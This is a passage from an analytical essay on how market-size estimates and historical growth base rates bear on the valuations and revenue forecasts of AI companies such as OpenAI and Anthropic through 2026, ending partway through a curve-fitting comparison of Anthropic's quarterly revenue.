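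The correction can take years because the evidence arrives slowly. A company that loses money while adding users looks much the same whether it will eventually dominate its market or go bankrupt. Investors who think a listed company is overpriced can short it by borrowing shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. But they can lose a great deal if the price keeps rising first, and they usually can't bet against a private start-up.

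The three cases that Cornell and Damodaran studied ended at different speeds. In *The Market is Huge! Revisiting the Big Market Delusion*, Damodaran (2019) recounts that an index of internet companies rose 250 percent in 1999 and was worth $2.9 trillion in early 2000. Prices collapsed over the following months, and more than two thirds of the listed online retailers failed. In October 2018, the ten largest cannabis companies were worth $48 billion, more than 20 times their combined revenue. Cannabis shares lost over half their value in the next year. He saw only a gradual slowdown in online advertising.

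In *The Macro Delusion*, Damodaran (2015) expects the overpricing to be greatest when a market is large and young and one company could win most of it. AI fits that description, but his prediction rests on reasoning, and he has not measured the overpricing across markets.

### Adding up what share prices imply

Damodaran tests for such a delusion by working out how much revenue each company would need to justify its price, then comparing the total with the likely size of the market. In October 2013 investors valued Google's business at $240.6 billion, counting its shares and debts minus its cash. Damodaran assumed that Google would keep 22.5 percent of its revenue as profit before tax, that it would gain $1.50 of yearly sales for each extra dollar invested, and that investors wanted a return of 10 percent a year. He then raised the growth rate until the calculated value matched the price.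 At that rate, Google's revenue would have to grow from $56.6 billion to $168.3 billion by 2023.

He did the same for the other listed companies that depended on online advertising, counting only their advertising revenue, and repeated it in 2015. The last row of the table shows what happened later.

| | Test of 2013, for 2023 | Test of 2015, for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising revenue that share prices implied | $319 billion | $523 billion |
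| Damodaran's optimistic estimate of the whole market | $303 billion | $466 billion |
| Online share of all advertising in that estimate | 40% | 50% |
| Later outcome | $370 billion for Google and Facebook alone | roughly $650 billion for the whole market |

Both times the companies needed more revenue than the entire market, even though Damodaran had left out private companies such as Snapchat. The excess in 2013 was only $16 billion, however, and correcting some doubtful inputs might have removed it. A reader pointed out that most of LinkedIn's revenue came from recruiters, and that much of Yahoo's value came from its stakes in other companies, including the Chinese retailer Alibaba. Damodaran agreed. On the other hand, if investors had wanted a return of 12 percent a year instead of 10, the implied revenue would have been over $400 billion.

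The larger error was in the estimate of the market. *How Phillippe Laffont taught me to use my imagination*, a post on the investor blog thirdpillarvalue, reports that more than 70 percent of advertising spending was digital by 2025. Damodaran had assumed 50 percent, or $466 billion, which implies about $932 billion for all advertising. Seventy percent of that is about $650 billion, well above the $523 billion that looked impossible in 2015. In other slides, Damodaran credits Google and Facebook with expanding the advertising business by drawing in new customers, much as Uber did with taxis.

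Companies cannot collectively win more than 100 percent of a market. But checking whether investors expect them to requires a forecast of the market's size, which can be as wrong as the forecasts it is supposed to check.

The market for electric cars was easier to estimate because people already bought cars and nobody expected them to buy several times as many. Research Affiliates' *Big Market Delusion* (2021) found that eight electric-vehicle specialists were worth $1.0 trillion in January 2021. All the large traditional carmakers together were worth $1.1 trillion and had about 42 times the specialists' revenue. Traditional carmakers traded at 1.1 times their yearly sales on average. At that ratio, the specialists would have needed about $900 billion of yearly sales, more than three times Toyota's, to justify their market value. Their shares had also risen together, although they were rivals.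 If investors expected Tesla to dominate the industry, the other seven companies' shares should have fallen.

Damodaran applied the test to AI in August 2026, in *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!*. He put the combined price of AI companies at $5 trillion and assumed that they would eventually keep 20 percent of revenue as profit. To justify that price, they would need $5 trillion in yearly revenue if the market takes ten years to mature, and over $8 trillion if it takes fifteen. The fund manager Roger Montgomery estimates current revenue from AI products at under $250 billion. To reach $5 trillion in ten years, that revenue would have to grow at least twentyfold, or about 35 percent a year.

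Damodaran would need the size of the whole market to finish the test, and he says his method cannot provide it. Peterson assumed three market sizes for 2036. The companies would need two and a half times the smallest, all of the middle one, and half of the largest.

### When one winner pays for the losers

Investors can make money in a market where most companies fail. Suppose they put $10 million into each of the twenty dental billing companies, $200 million in all. Nineteen fail, and the survivor is eventually worth $600 million. Nearly every founder was wrong, but anyone who backed all twenty equally has tripled their money. One possible reason so many new businesses fail, which Camerer and Lovallo themselves listed, is that founders know the odds are poor but enter anyway because the prize is large, as people do when they buy lottery tickets.

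The investors' return depends on the price they pay. If excitement about the market pushes the cost of the same twenty stakes up to $800 million, they lose a quarter of their money even with the same winner. Cornell and Damodaran's claim is about the price of the whole group, so neither a list of bankruptcies nor a single great success is enough to settle whether it is true.

Electric car stocks allow a rough check of whether one winner's gains can make up for the other companies' losses. According to Research Affiliates' *The EV Shakeout* (2025), the electric car specialists other than Tesla lost about 60 percent of their value as a group between the end of 2020 and the end of 2024. The truck maker Nikola fell from $15.5 billion to $100 million. Tesla gained about 72 percent, slightly more than the 66 percent return on the S&P 500. Tesla made up three quarters of the group's value at the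 start, so $100 spread across all the companies in proportion to their value would have become roughly $139. Tesla's gains more than covered the other companies' losses, but the same $100 in an S&P 500 index fund would have become $166.

Earlier investors did far better. The specialists' shares had gained 363 percent in the three years before that, so people who bought at the end of 2017 could lose much of that gain and still make a profit. Dot-com shares followed a similar pattern. Amazon lost 90 percent of its value in the crash and was later worth over $1 trillion, but none of the ten most valuable technology shares in early 2000 had beaten the S&P 500 fifteen years later.

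Research Affiliates has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it designs investment funds that weight companies by measures such as sales instead of share price, and those funds look better when popular shares do badly. The price records are public, though, and the choice of starting date matters more than who collected them.

Society can gain even when investors lose. Damodaran opposes attempts to prevent bubbles because he thinks the innovation they fund is worth more than the damage from volatile prices. He notes that the dot-com boom changed how people shop, travel and communicate. Such gains are a reason for governments to tolerate a good deal of overconfidence.

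### Who benefits from a large figure

Founders have a practical reason to present a big market. Don Valentine, who founded the venture capital firm Sequoia, believed that a company is very unlikely to become big unless it goes after a big market. A founder who tells a firm like Sequoia about a realistic $36 million of sales may not get a second meeting, so even one who trusts that number is tempted to lead with the $6 billion that dentists pay their billing clerks.

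Venture capitalists gain more from a great success than they lose from a failure. They typically charge their investors about 2 percent of the fund each year and keep 20 percent of any gain. On a $200 million fund that triples in ten years, they earn up to $40 million in fees and $80 million from the gain. If every company fails, they still keep the fees, and most of the lost money belonged to other people. Managers with poor results struggle to raise another fund, which limits how reckless they can be. But they often try to raise the next fund before the companies in the current one have succeeded or failed, when a large market estimate helps them justify the values they assign to those companies.

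Market research firms sell forecasts both to companies that sell technology and to companies that buy it. Sellers subscribe to the research and pay to reprint favourable reports, while buyers subscribe for advice on what to choose. The sociologists Neil Pollock and Robin Williams, who studied Gartner and similar firms, call them "promissory organisations" because their business is to produce expectations about technology.

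Firms that sell market forecasts have some reason to be accurate, especially about the next year or two, since clients set budgets with those numbers and can cancel if they prove useless. They have less reason to be accurate about ten years ahead, because the forecast brings in money now and few clients will remember it when the date arrives. People also buy reports on markets they are thinking of entering, so even an honest firm will publish more about fields that look promising than about those that don't.

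If a founder's slide, an investor's valuation and a published forecast agree on the size of a market, their agreement is weak evidence that the figure is right, because the founder may have taken it from the forecast and the investor from the founder. That doesn't mean the figure is too high.

### Forecasts that were too low

Optimism and self-interest can't explain every error in forecasts of new markets, because they push forecasts up, and those for solar power and mobile phones were far too low. These forecasts were low partly because forecasters underestimated how much the products would improve or fall in price, and greater confidence in their own abilities would not have corrected that.

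The entry experiments also suggest that companies will miss some opportunities. Too few people chose the hard quiz, and those who did could expect to earn twice as much. Companies may also underrate their chances in a market that looks technically difficult, as mobile phones did in 1980.

Both kinds of error can occur in the same market. Twitter took in about $5.1 billion in 2021, its last full year as a listed company. That was a ninth of what the analyst had forecast and less than half of what Damodaran had forecast for 2023. Facebook needed $129 billion in revenue in 2025 to justify its 2015 share price, and it passed that amount in 2023.

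## What growth and market share companies have achieved

An investor who knew how large online advertising would become could not have known from that alone to back Facebook rather than Twitter. An investor can also check a revenue plan against a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred among comparable past cases. If a company with $5 billion in sales plans to grow by 45 percent a year, the investor can look up how many companies of that size have grown that fast.

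### How often fast growth lasts

*The Base Rate Book* (Mauboussin, 2016) gives these rates for the world's 1,000 largest listed companies by market value, from 1950 to 2015. Mauboussin grouped the companies by annual sales, in 2015 dollars, and measured growth after inflation. The table adds up his figures for every company above a given growth rate.

| Sales at the start | Grew 20%+ a year for 5 years | Grew 20%+ a year for 10 years | Grew 45%+ a year for 5 years | Grew 45%+ a year for 10 years |
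|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $325 million | 27% | 18% | 7.2% | 2.1% |
| $1.25–2 billion | 8.1% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| $4.5–7 billion | 4.7% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| $12–25 billion | 3.2% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Over $50 billion | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The top row overstates the growth to expect from an ordinary start-up. Companies with such small sales got into the sample only if investors already valued them highly, often because they expected them to grow. The sample also excludes companies that didn't last the full five or ten years, and about half of public companies disappear within ten years of listing, mostly through mergers.

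In February 2015, Elon Musk hoped that Tesla's sales would grow by 50 percent a year for a decade, from about $6 billion to $346 billion. No company in Mauboussin's data that started at Tesla's size had managed even 35 percent. Tesla's sales were about $95 billion in 2025, little more than a quarter of the goal, but they had still grown by about 32 percent a year before adjusting for inflation. An investor who rightly doubted Musk's number would have been badly wrong to conclude that Tesla would be an ordinary carmaker.

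Mauboussin also found that analysts' three-year growth forecasts for large companies had a standard deviation of 8.3 percentage points, compared with 18.7 for actual past growth. He attributes the difference to overconfidence. But some of the difference is reasonable, because an analyst who knows that one company in ten will triple its sales, but not which one, should not forecast a tripling for any of them.

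Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok (2003), in *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates*, used a broader sample, averaging 2,900 listed US companies a year between 1951 and 1998. They measured sales per share and assumed that shareholders reinvested their dividends, which adds a couple of percentage points to a typical company's growth. Even so, only one company in ten grew faster than 18 percent a year over ten years, and one in fifty faster than 27.6 percent. Among large companies, one in fifty grew faster than 22 percent a year.

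Chan and colleagues also tested whether fast growers keep growing fast. If growth were pure luck, a company would have a one-in-two chance of beating the median each year, and 3.1 percent of companies would beat it five years in a row. For sales growth, 6.3 percent did, but for profit growth only 3.0 percent did, which is no better than luck. They suggest that a company can keep raising sales by cutting prices or opening new stores, but that its profit margins then tend to shrink. A start-up's rapid sales growth is therefore some evidence that its sales will keep growing, but much weaker evidence about its future profits.

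### AI companies' plans and the record

In autumn 2025, OpenAI projected revenue of $145 billion in 2029, up from $3.7 billion in 2024. That requires growth of 108 percent a year for five years. Mauboussin and Callahan (2026), in *Bayes and Base Rates*, looked for precedents among US public companies that started with $2 billion to $5 billion in sales. They found none in 18,897 five-year periods between 1950 and 2024. The average company grew by 7 percent a year.

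If something has never happened in N cases, a common rule is to estimate its chance as 1/(N + 2), which here gives about 1 in 19,000. That estimate is too low, because the periods come from only 2,229 companies and overlap heavily. For example, a company's growth from 1990 to 1995 shares four years with its growth from 1991 to 1996. Counting each company once gives a chance that is still only about 1 in 2,200.

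OpenAI had about $13 billion in revenue in 2025. To reach the $200 billion it projected for 2030, it would have to grow by 73 percent a year, and no company that began with $6.5 billion or more had done that for five years. Oracle plans to grow its cloud business from $10 billion to $166 billion in five years, or 75 percent a year, which also has no precedent. Oracle had signed contracts for much of this revenue, which is better evidence than a forecast, but the revenue still depends on its customers being able to pay.

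Base rates can go out of date. In 2017, The Economist quoted an analyst who expected Amazon's sales to grow by 16 percent a year, from $136 billion in 2016 to $517 billion in 2025. Citing Mauboussin's data, the magazine noted that no company that large had ever grown so fast for so long. Amazon's sales reached $514 billion in 2022, three years early.

*The Impact of Intangibles on Base Rates* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2021) attributes such surprises partly to software, patents and other assets that companies can reuse at little cost. Median growth over five years was 7.9 percent a year for US technology companies and 5.0 percent for manufacturers, and technology companies' results also varied more. The growth advantage is much less clear for big companies. Among those with $5 billion to $10 billion in sales, the median technology company grew more slowly than the median company overall.

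Nvidia's growth is a more recent case, and it comes close to what OpenAI needs. Nvidia had sales of $16.7 billion in the year to January 2021, and the investor Tunguz puts its annual revenue at $215 billion in 2026. Its sales therefore grew about 67 percent a year for five years, the last part of which is too recent to be in Mauboussin and Callahan's data. Nvidia earned much of that money by selling chips for the same AI boom, so its growth shows that customers can increase their spending this fast, but not that they will spend as much on OpenAI's models.

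OpenAI is also ahead of its own path, which required about $22 billion of revenue in 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put its revenue run-rate above $40 billion by August. If OpenAI takes in $35 billion for the year, it will need to grow 55 percent a year for four more years. That is far more plausible than growing 108 percent a year for five years, though in Mauboussin's older data only 0.3 percent of companies with over $25 billion in sales grew 45 percent or more a year for even three years.

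One year of extraordinary growth is weak evidence of how a company will grow over the next four. The vaccine maker Moderna's revenue rose from $0.8 billion in 2020 to $18.5 billion in 2021, then fell to about $3 billion by 2024.

### What became of the first sellers

Companies often justify fast growth by saying they need to be first in a new market. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, tested whether being first gives a company an advantage. They searched old magazines and books to find the first company to sell in each of 50 product categories, including video recorders, disposable nappies and chewing gum. In 14 categories, such as beer and soap, the market was too old for them to be sure which company was first, so their main results cover the other 36.

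The study also tracked the "early leader", the company with the largest share when sales began to grow quickly. On average, early leaders entered 13 years after the pioneers.

| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still the largest seller | 11% | 53% |

Earlier surveys put pioneers' average market share at about 30 percent, but they left out companies that had failed, whose share is zero. When Golder and Tellis left them out too, their average rose from 10 to 19 percent, so the omission explains about half of the difference. The rest probably comes from asking companies about their own history. In the main survey, 52 percent of businesses described themselves as pioneers, sometimes several in the same market. Successful companies also tend to get credit for being first. When Xerox entered the office copier business in 1959,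 Business Week counted about 30 manufacturers, most of them already selling copiers, yet many people think Xerox was the pioneer.

The early leaders' record is less useful to a founder than it looks, because a company can choose to enter a market first but can't choose to be the leader once sales take off. Many companies that waited for the right moment never became leaders. The pioneers' record may also be too favourable, because all 50 products found a lasting market, which leaves out pioneers of products that nobody wanted. But a pioneer with a small share, or one that later failed, may still have made good profits for a time.

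Pioneers of durable goods, such as microwave ovens, failed 67 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for goods that people use up and buy again. Golder and Tellis attribute the difference to faster technical change in durable goods. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* supports that explanation, finding that pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often where later entrants could use much better technology. AI models improve so fast that being first is unlikely to protect a seller for long.

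### Market size and the number of sellers

Whether a larger market has room for more companies depends on what they have to spend to compete, as the economist John Sutton showed in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991).

Suppose that customers spend a fixed total of S a year and that N equal companies compete for it. In a standard model of competition, each company takes 1/N of the revenue and keeps 1/N of that as its margin, so it earns S/N² before fixed costs. If every company has the same yearly fixed cost E, new ones keep entering until S/N² = E, which gives

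N = √(S/E)

The table applies this to dental billing tools, with a fixed cost of $6 million a year for each company. The top row uses the market ceiling of $600 million.

| Size of the market | Companies | Share of each | Revenue of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 million | 10 | 10% | $60 million |
| $6 billion | 32 | 3.2% | $190 million |
| $60 billion | 100 | 1% | $600 million |

When the market grows a hundredfold, each company's revenue grows only tenfold, because rivals take the rest. No company makes an unusual profit at any size.

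Now suppose that each company also chooses how much to spend on quality, and that customers prefer the better product. Let a 1 percent improvement in quality raise the company's quality spending F by β percent. In the same model, a company that improves its quality by 1 percent while its rivals stand still gains 1 percent of 2S(N − 1)²/N³ in yearly profit. Companies stop improving when the gain equals the cost:

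2S(N − 1)²/N³ = βF

Companies enter until F = S/N², as before. Substituting this for F and simplifying gives

N + 1/N = 2 + β/2

The size of the market doesn't affect how many companies it has room for. If β is 4, that number is about 3.7 whether customers spend $600 million or $600 billion. In a market ten times as large, each company spends ten times as much on quality, so a newcomer still can't afford to match them.

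The exact number depends on the model's assumptions, but Sutton's general result does not. He showed that where companies can win customers by outspending one another, the largest company's share cannot fall below some minimum, however large the market becomes. He compared 20 food and drink industries in six countries, and the results matched his theory. Large markets could support many small sellers in industries with little advertising, such as salt and sugar, but in industries that relied on advertising, a few companies stayed large even in the biggest countries.

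High spending alone does not keep a market concentrated. In a 1998 book, Sutton described makers of flowmeters, instruments that measure the flow of liquids and gases. These companies spent heavily on research, but different customers needed different kinds of meter, so the best maker of one kind could not take over the rest of the market.

### Frontier models and the applications built on them

The market for frontier models, the most capable AI models, is a fairly good fit for Sutton's case of rivals outspending each other. Developers spend billions of dollars on training, and customers pay more for better results. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) lists July prices from $4.25 to $50 per million output tokens for leading developers' models, a gap that would be hard to sustain if customers thought the models were interchangeable.

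Few companies have a large share of the market. You and Bye estimated OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined run-rate at $105 billion in August 2026, when the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion. Every other company devoted to developing models had a run-rate below $1 billion at the latest count, though Google and other large technology companies also sell their own models. The split between OpenAI and Anthropic is less certain because they count some sales through cloud companies differently. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) notes that Anthropic records everything the customer pays, while OpenAI records only the part it receives, so comparing their revenues exaggerates Anthropic's lead.

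Surveys and payment records also show different market shares. Menlo Ventures (2025) asked businesses which models they used in working products, while a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* reports how large companies said they divided their spending. Ramp, which handles companies' expenses, counts how many of its customers pay each developer. The October figures come from its *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025) and the April figures from Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026).

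| Source | Date | What it measures | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | 2023 | Share of businesses' use | 50% | not stated |
| Menlo Ventures | mid-2025 | Share of businesses' use | 25% | 32% |
| a16z | after May 2025 | Share of large companies' spending | about 56% | not stated |
| Ramp | October 2025 | Businesses that pay the developer | 35.8% | 14.3% |
| Axios, from Ramp | April 2026 | Businesses that pay the developer | 32.3% | 34.4% |

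Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic and a16z in OpenAI, and each found its own company ahead. They asked different businesses different questions, so both results may be honest, but neither should settle the matter. Ramp has no such stake, but its customers are mostly American, and The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026) notes that Ramp's index doesn't account for how much each business spends. A business can also pay several developers, so Ramp's percentages are not market shares. Kharazian's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) reports that 16 percent paid both Anthropic and OpenAI in early 2026, twice as many as a year before.

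These sources do agree that a few companies lead and that Anthropic gained quickly. Sutton's theory predicts how many large companies a market will have, but not which companies they will be. OpenAI began selling access to its GPT-3 model in 2020 and had lost its lead among Ramp's customers six years later. This is similar to the pioneers in Golder and Tellis's sample, which typically led for five years.

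Cheap open models could still break up this market. Kharazian (2026), in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, describes switching costs between two leading coding tools as minimal, and reports that platforms offering open models were among Ramp's fastest-growing sellers. But Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found no visible loss of business customers at OpenAI or Anthropic. The market may split in two. A few developers can keep outspending everyone else where customers will pay for the best model. For work such as translation, where a cheaper model is good enough, many companies can host the same open model and compete on price.

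Applications look more like Sutton's fixed-cost case. They are cheap to build, and a dental billing tool is little use to a law firm, so there is room for many sellers. In December 2025, Menlo Ventures (2025) counted at least 50 AI products with more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue, and found that applications received over half of businesses' AI spending. That count includes access to the models themselves, which brings in some of the largest revenues.

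The markets for some applications will probably become concentrated. If dentists choose whichever tool recovers the most from insurers, the sellers could try to outspend each other on research and data, and only three or four might survive. Model developers can also enter the market for a valuable application themselves, as Anthropic did with Claude Code.

### How few start-ups become large

About half of new businesses survive for five years, according to Mauboussin. In a 2013 paper for the Kauffman Foundation, Paul Kedrosky estimated that only 125 to 250 of the US companies founded each year eventually reach $100 million in yearly revenue. Americans start roughly half a million businesses with employees each year, so between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 2,000 reach that size.

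Most of those businesses are firms such as restaurants and builders, whose owners never aimed for $100 million. The consultancy McKinsey looked at about 3,000 software and internet companies in 2014 and found that 28 percent had reached $100 million and 3 percent had reached $1 billion. That sample overstates the odds, because companies that closed early seldom leave sales records. The odds for a new AI company with venture funding lie somewhere between those two groups' rates, a range so wide that the choice of comparison group affects the estimate more than any detail of the company's plan. Menlo's 50 products can't narrow the range, because nobody knows how many others were tried.

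Investors' returns are just as uneven. Correlation Ventures, an investment firm, examined more than 21,000 venture financings from 2004 to 2013. About 65 percent returned less than the amount invested, and 4 percent returned more than ten times that amount. Horsley Bridge, which invests in venture funds, found that 6 percent of its funds' investments produced about 60 percent of the returns.

### "We need only 1 percent"

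Founders often tell investors that they need only 1 percent of a huge market. For the dental billing company, 1 percent of the clerks' $6 billion pay is $60 million. At $6,000 per practice, the company would need 10,000 practices to reach that. This is a third of the practices that now buy such a tool and a sixth of those whose records its tool can work with. To grow from $9 million to $60 million in five years, the company would have to grow by 46 percent a year. About 7 percent of the smallest companies in Mauboussin's data grew that fast, and even the smallest companies in that data were already among the most valuable in the world.

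One percent of SpaceX's $28.5 trillion market estimate is $285 billion, or 15 times its 2025 revenue. SpaceX would need 15 years to reach that amount if its revenue grew 20 percent a year. Fewer than 1 percent of companies of its size have sustained that growth rate for ten years.

Many new companies end up with no market share, so a forecast of 1 percent is less cautious than it sounds. Suppose 100 companies enter a market, 95 fail, and the other five get 20 percent each. The average share is 1 percent, so an investor who backs all 100 could reasonably use that figure. But a founder who hires staff and rents offices for a 1 percent share is preparing for a result that none of the companies had.

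A 1 percent share may also be too small to sustain a company. In the $600 million dental market, it brings in $6 million a year, all of which would go to the fixed costs in Sutton's model. The problem is worse where rivals compete on quality. If four developers shared a $1 trillion market for AI models, each would spend $62.5 billion a year on quality, according to the formula S/N². A fifth company with 1 percent of the market would have $10 billion in revenue, so it could not match their spending and would need customers with special requirements.

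Small market shares are normal in trades such as building or accountancy, where fixed costs are low and customers want a local firm. Even there, founders should calculate their share rather than start by assuming one. The dental founders' three-year target of $36 million is 0.6 percent of the clerks' total pay, but they reached it by counting likely customers, so an investor can check it.

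## AI revenue up to 2026 compared with forecasts

Anthropic's revenue was $197 million in the last quarter of 2024 and 86 times as much seven quarters later. OpenAI started with more revenue and grew more slowly. The table gives both companies' actual revenue in billions of dollars, not run rates.

| Quarter | Anthropic | OpenAI | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 0.197 | not stated | |
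| July–September 2025 | 1.38 | about 3.5 | about 4.9 |
| October–December 2025 | 2.04 | not stated | |
| January–March 2026 | 4.73 | 5.7 | 10.4 |
| April–June 2026 | 11.56 | 6.7 | 18.3 |
| July–September 2026 | 16.96 | 10.0 | 27.0 |

Anthropic's figures come from its prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, and in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). OpenAI's figures come from press reports of what it told investors, collected in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). A few figures are calculated from growth rates or yearly totals.

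Anthropic's growth fell from 144 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 47 percent in the third, while OpenAI's rose from 18 percent to nearly 50. Some customers were probably moving from one company to the other. The two companies' combined revenue grew by about 75 percent and then 48 percent, a milder slowdown than Anthropic's alone. (The sum is rough, because the two companies count sales through cloud companies differently.)

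Run rates are higher than these figures suggest. OpenAI told investors that it ended September with a run rate of roughly $50 billion, but four quarters at the third quarter's revenue would total $40 billion. A $50 billion run rate equals about $4.2 billion a month. If September brought in that much, July and August averaged $2.9 billion. Either sales jumped in September or OpenAI based its figure on a few unusually good weeks.

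Run rates go back further than the quarterly figures. You and Bye put the two companies' combined run rate at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion that August. For all generative AI, they cite the newsletter Exponential View, which tried to remove double counting and estimated $175 billion in June 2026. Google's part of that is hard to check because, according to *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* (Heninger and Kidd, 2025), its AI laboratory, DeepMind, had published no revenue figures since 2020.

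IDC forecasts $497 billion in spending on AI servers and storage in 2026, nearly three times the $175 billion. Most of that spending is a cost to the companies that sell AI.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Between November 2024 and January 2025, 421 people answered at least part of a survey about AI progress, described in AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*. One question asked for the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, which turned out to be about $30.5 billion. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the respondents' combined forecast was too low, although they were about right on how well AI models would do in tests.

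Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who took the survey, published her own score on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Her forecast of about $17 billion was 44 percent too low. Nine people who answered the same question on Metaculus in February 2025 did little better. Their median forecast in *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported annualized revenues* (2025) was $18.2 billion. However, they gave a one in four chance that the total would exceed $26.2 billion, so the outcome was not far outside what they thought possible.

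About half of Cotra's error came from her starting point. The survey's organisers gave a combined run rate of about $4.5 billion for the end of 2024, and she multiplied it by nearly four. But the latest OpenAI figure in the survey's background notes was from August 2024, and revenue was growing so fast that a four-month-old figure was badly out of date. A friend of Cotra's later put the true total at about $6.4 billion. With that starting point, the same multiple would have given $24 billion, only about 20 percent too low.

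Her error also looks smaller when measured in time. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic grew about 4.7-fold during 2025. At that pace, it takes four and a half months to grow from $17 billion to $30.5 billion, so her forecast matched the run rate in mid-August.

Cotra's median forecast for December 2026 was a combined run rate of $110 billion for the same three companies, with a one-in-five chance of less than $60 billion and a one-in-five chance of more than $300 billion. Sacra estimates that Anthropic alone reached $80 billion by the end of October. Adding OpenAI's $50 billion for September gives $130 billion, so her median will again be too low unless sales fall before the end of the year.

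### What the companies expected

OpenAI's forecasts for its 2025 revenue were close to the actual figure. In September 2024 it projected $11.6 billion, and it later raised this to $12.7 billion. It took in about $13 billion.

Anthropic's forecasts were far too low. Heninger and Kidd report that it projected $2.2 billion in revenue for 2025, less than half of the $4.6 billion it took in. For 2027, its main forecast was $12 billion and its most optimistic was $34.5 billion. Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so it must have passed the higher 2027 forecast within weeks of the end of September, more than a year early.

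The company's forecast was more accurate over a few months. In the spring of 2026, it expected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Actual revenue was 6 percent higher.

xAI shows how unreliable a young company's projections can be. In February 2025 it expected revenue of $100 million for the year. By June it expected $1 billion, having taken in $50 million in the first quarter. You and Bye put its run rate below $1 billion in late 2025 or after, so the second forecast was probably too high.

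| Forecast | Made in | Amount | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra: three companies' run rate, end of 2025 | 2024 | $17 billion | $30.5 billion | 44% too low |
| Metaculus: the same | 2025 | $18.2 billion | $30.5 billion | 40% too low |
| OpenAI: its revenue in 2025 | 2024 | $11.6 billion | about $13 billion | 11% too low |
| OpenAI: the same | 2025 | $12.7 billion | about $13 billion | 2% too low |
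| Anthropic: its revenue in 2025 | 2025 | $2.2 billion | $4.6 billion | 52% too low |
| xAI: its revenue in 2025 | 2025 | $1 billion | probably less | too high |
| Anthropic: its revenue in April–June 2026 | 2026 | $10.9 billion | $11.6 billion | 6% too low |
| Anthropic: its revenue in 2027, highest case | 2025 | $34.5 billion | $33.2 billion in nine months of 2026 | too low |

Most of these forecasts were too low, unlike the growth-market forecasts that Schnaars collected. But the sample is small, and it is favourable because it leaves out the AI start-ups that failed.

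Heninger and Kidd noticed in 2025 that the companies were forecasting much slower growth than they had been achieving. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have reached $1.4 trillion in 2029, but the company projected only $100 billion or $125 billion. So far the trend has predicted revenue better than the forecast. If OpenAI's sales in the last quarter of 2026 match its September run rate, it will take in about $35 billion for the year, 2.7 times as much as in 2025. This doesn't mean it will reach $1.4 trillion, because growth could still slow enough later in the decade to make the 2029 forecast right.

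### Bain's range and Sequoia's questions

Bain's 2024 forecast of $780 billion to $990 billion for AI hardware and software in 2027 now looks too low. Whalen's total for 2026 is already about $940 billion, though it includes services, which Bain left out. Gartner's figures for infrastructure and software add up to about $2 trillion in 2026, twice the top of Bain's range, but Gartner counts consumer devices. If Whalen's total grows 47.5 percent in 2027, the rate Gartner expects for its own total, it will reach $1.4 trillion, about 40 percent above Bain's highest figure.

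Most of the total is equipment bought in advance, so it would have exceeded Bain's forecast even if AI had disappointed all its users. David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, raised this problem in September 2023, when Nvidia was selling about $50 billion of AI chips a year. Cahn doubled that figure to include electricity, buildings and the other costs of a data centre, then doubled it again so that the companies using the chips could earn a 50 percent margin. One year's chips would therefore have to bring in $200 billion over their lifetime. In June 2024 he repeated the calculation with chip sales of $150 billion and got $600 billion.

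These amounts were thresholds rather than forecasts, so they could not turn out too high or too low, but revenue can be compared with them over time. At the start of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate of about 1 percent of Cahn's first figure. By June 2026, the run rate of all generative AI was close to $200 billion, so anyone who had thought that amount was out of reach was wrong.

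The revenue the industry needs has also grown. Doubling IDC's $497 billion to allow for the margin gives about $1 trillion, before the costs of electricity and buildings. The industry has several years to earn that from the chips, but it buys a new and larger batch every year. A run rate of $175 billion is about 18 percent of $1 trillion. Defenders tend to cite the rise in the share of needed revenue that the industry earns, from almost none to nearly a fifth, while sceptics tend to cite the growth in the shortfall, from about $200 billion to more than $800 billion.

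### What a few fast quarters can tell

A short record of growth is compatible with very different futures. One way to see this is to fit two curves to the six quarters of Anthropic's revenue in the first table. Let R be quarterly revenue in billions of dollars, and t the number of quarters since the end of 2024. The best fit with a constant growth rate is

ln R = −1.67 + 0.651t

which means growth of 92 percent every quarter. The other curve assumes that growth, measured on the same logarithmic scale, is 10 percent smaller each quarter than in the quarter before:

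ln R = 6.73 − 8.57 × 0.9^t

| Quarter | Actual | Constant growth | Slowing growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | $0.197 billion | $0.19 billion | $0.16 billion |
| July–September 2025 | $1.38 billion | $1.32 billion | $1.63 billion |
| October–December 2025 | $2.04 billion | $2.54 billion | $3.04 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $4.73 billion | $4.87 billion | $5.32 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $11.56 billion | $9.34 billion | $8.83 billion |
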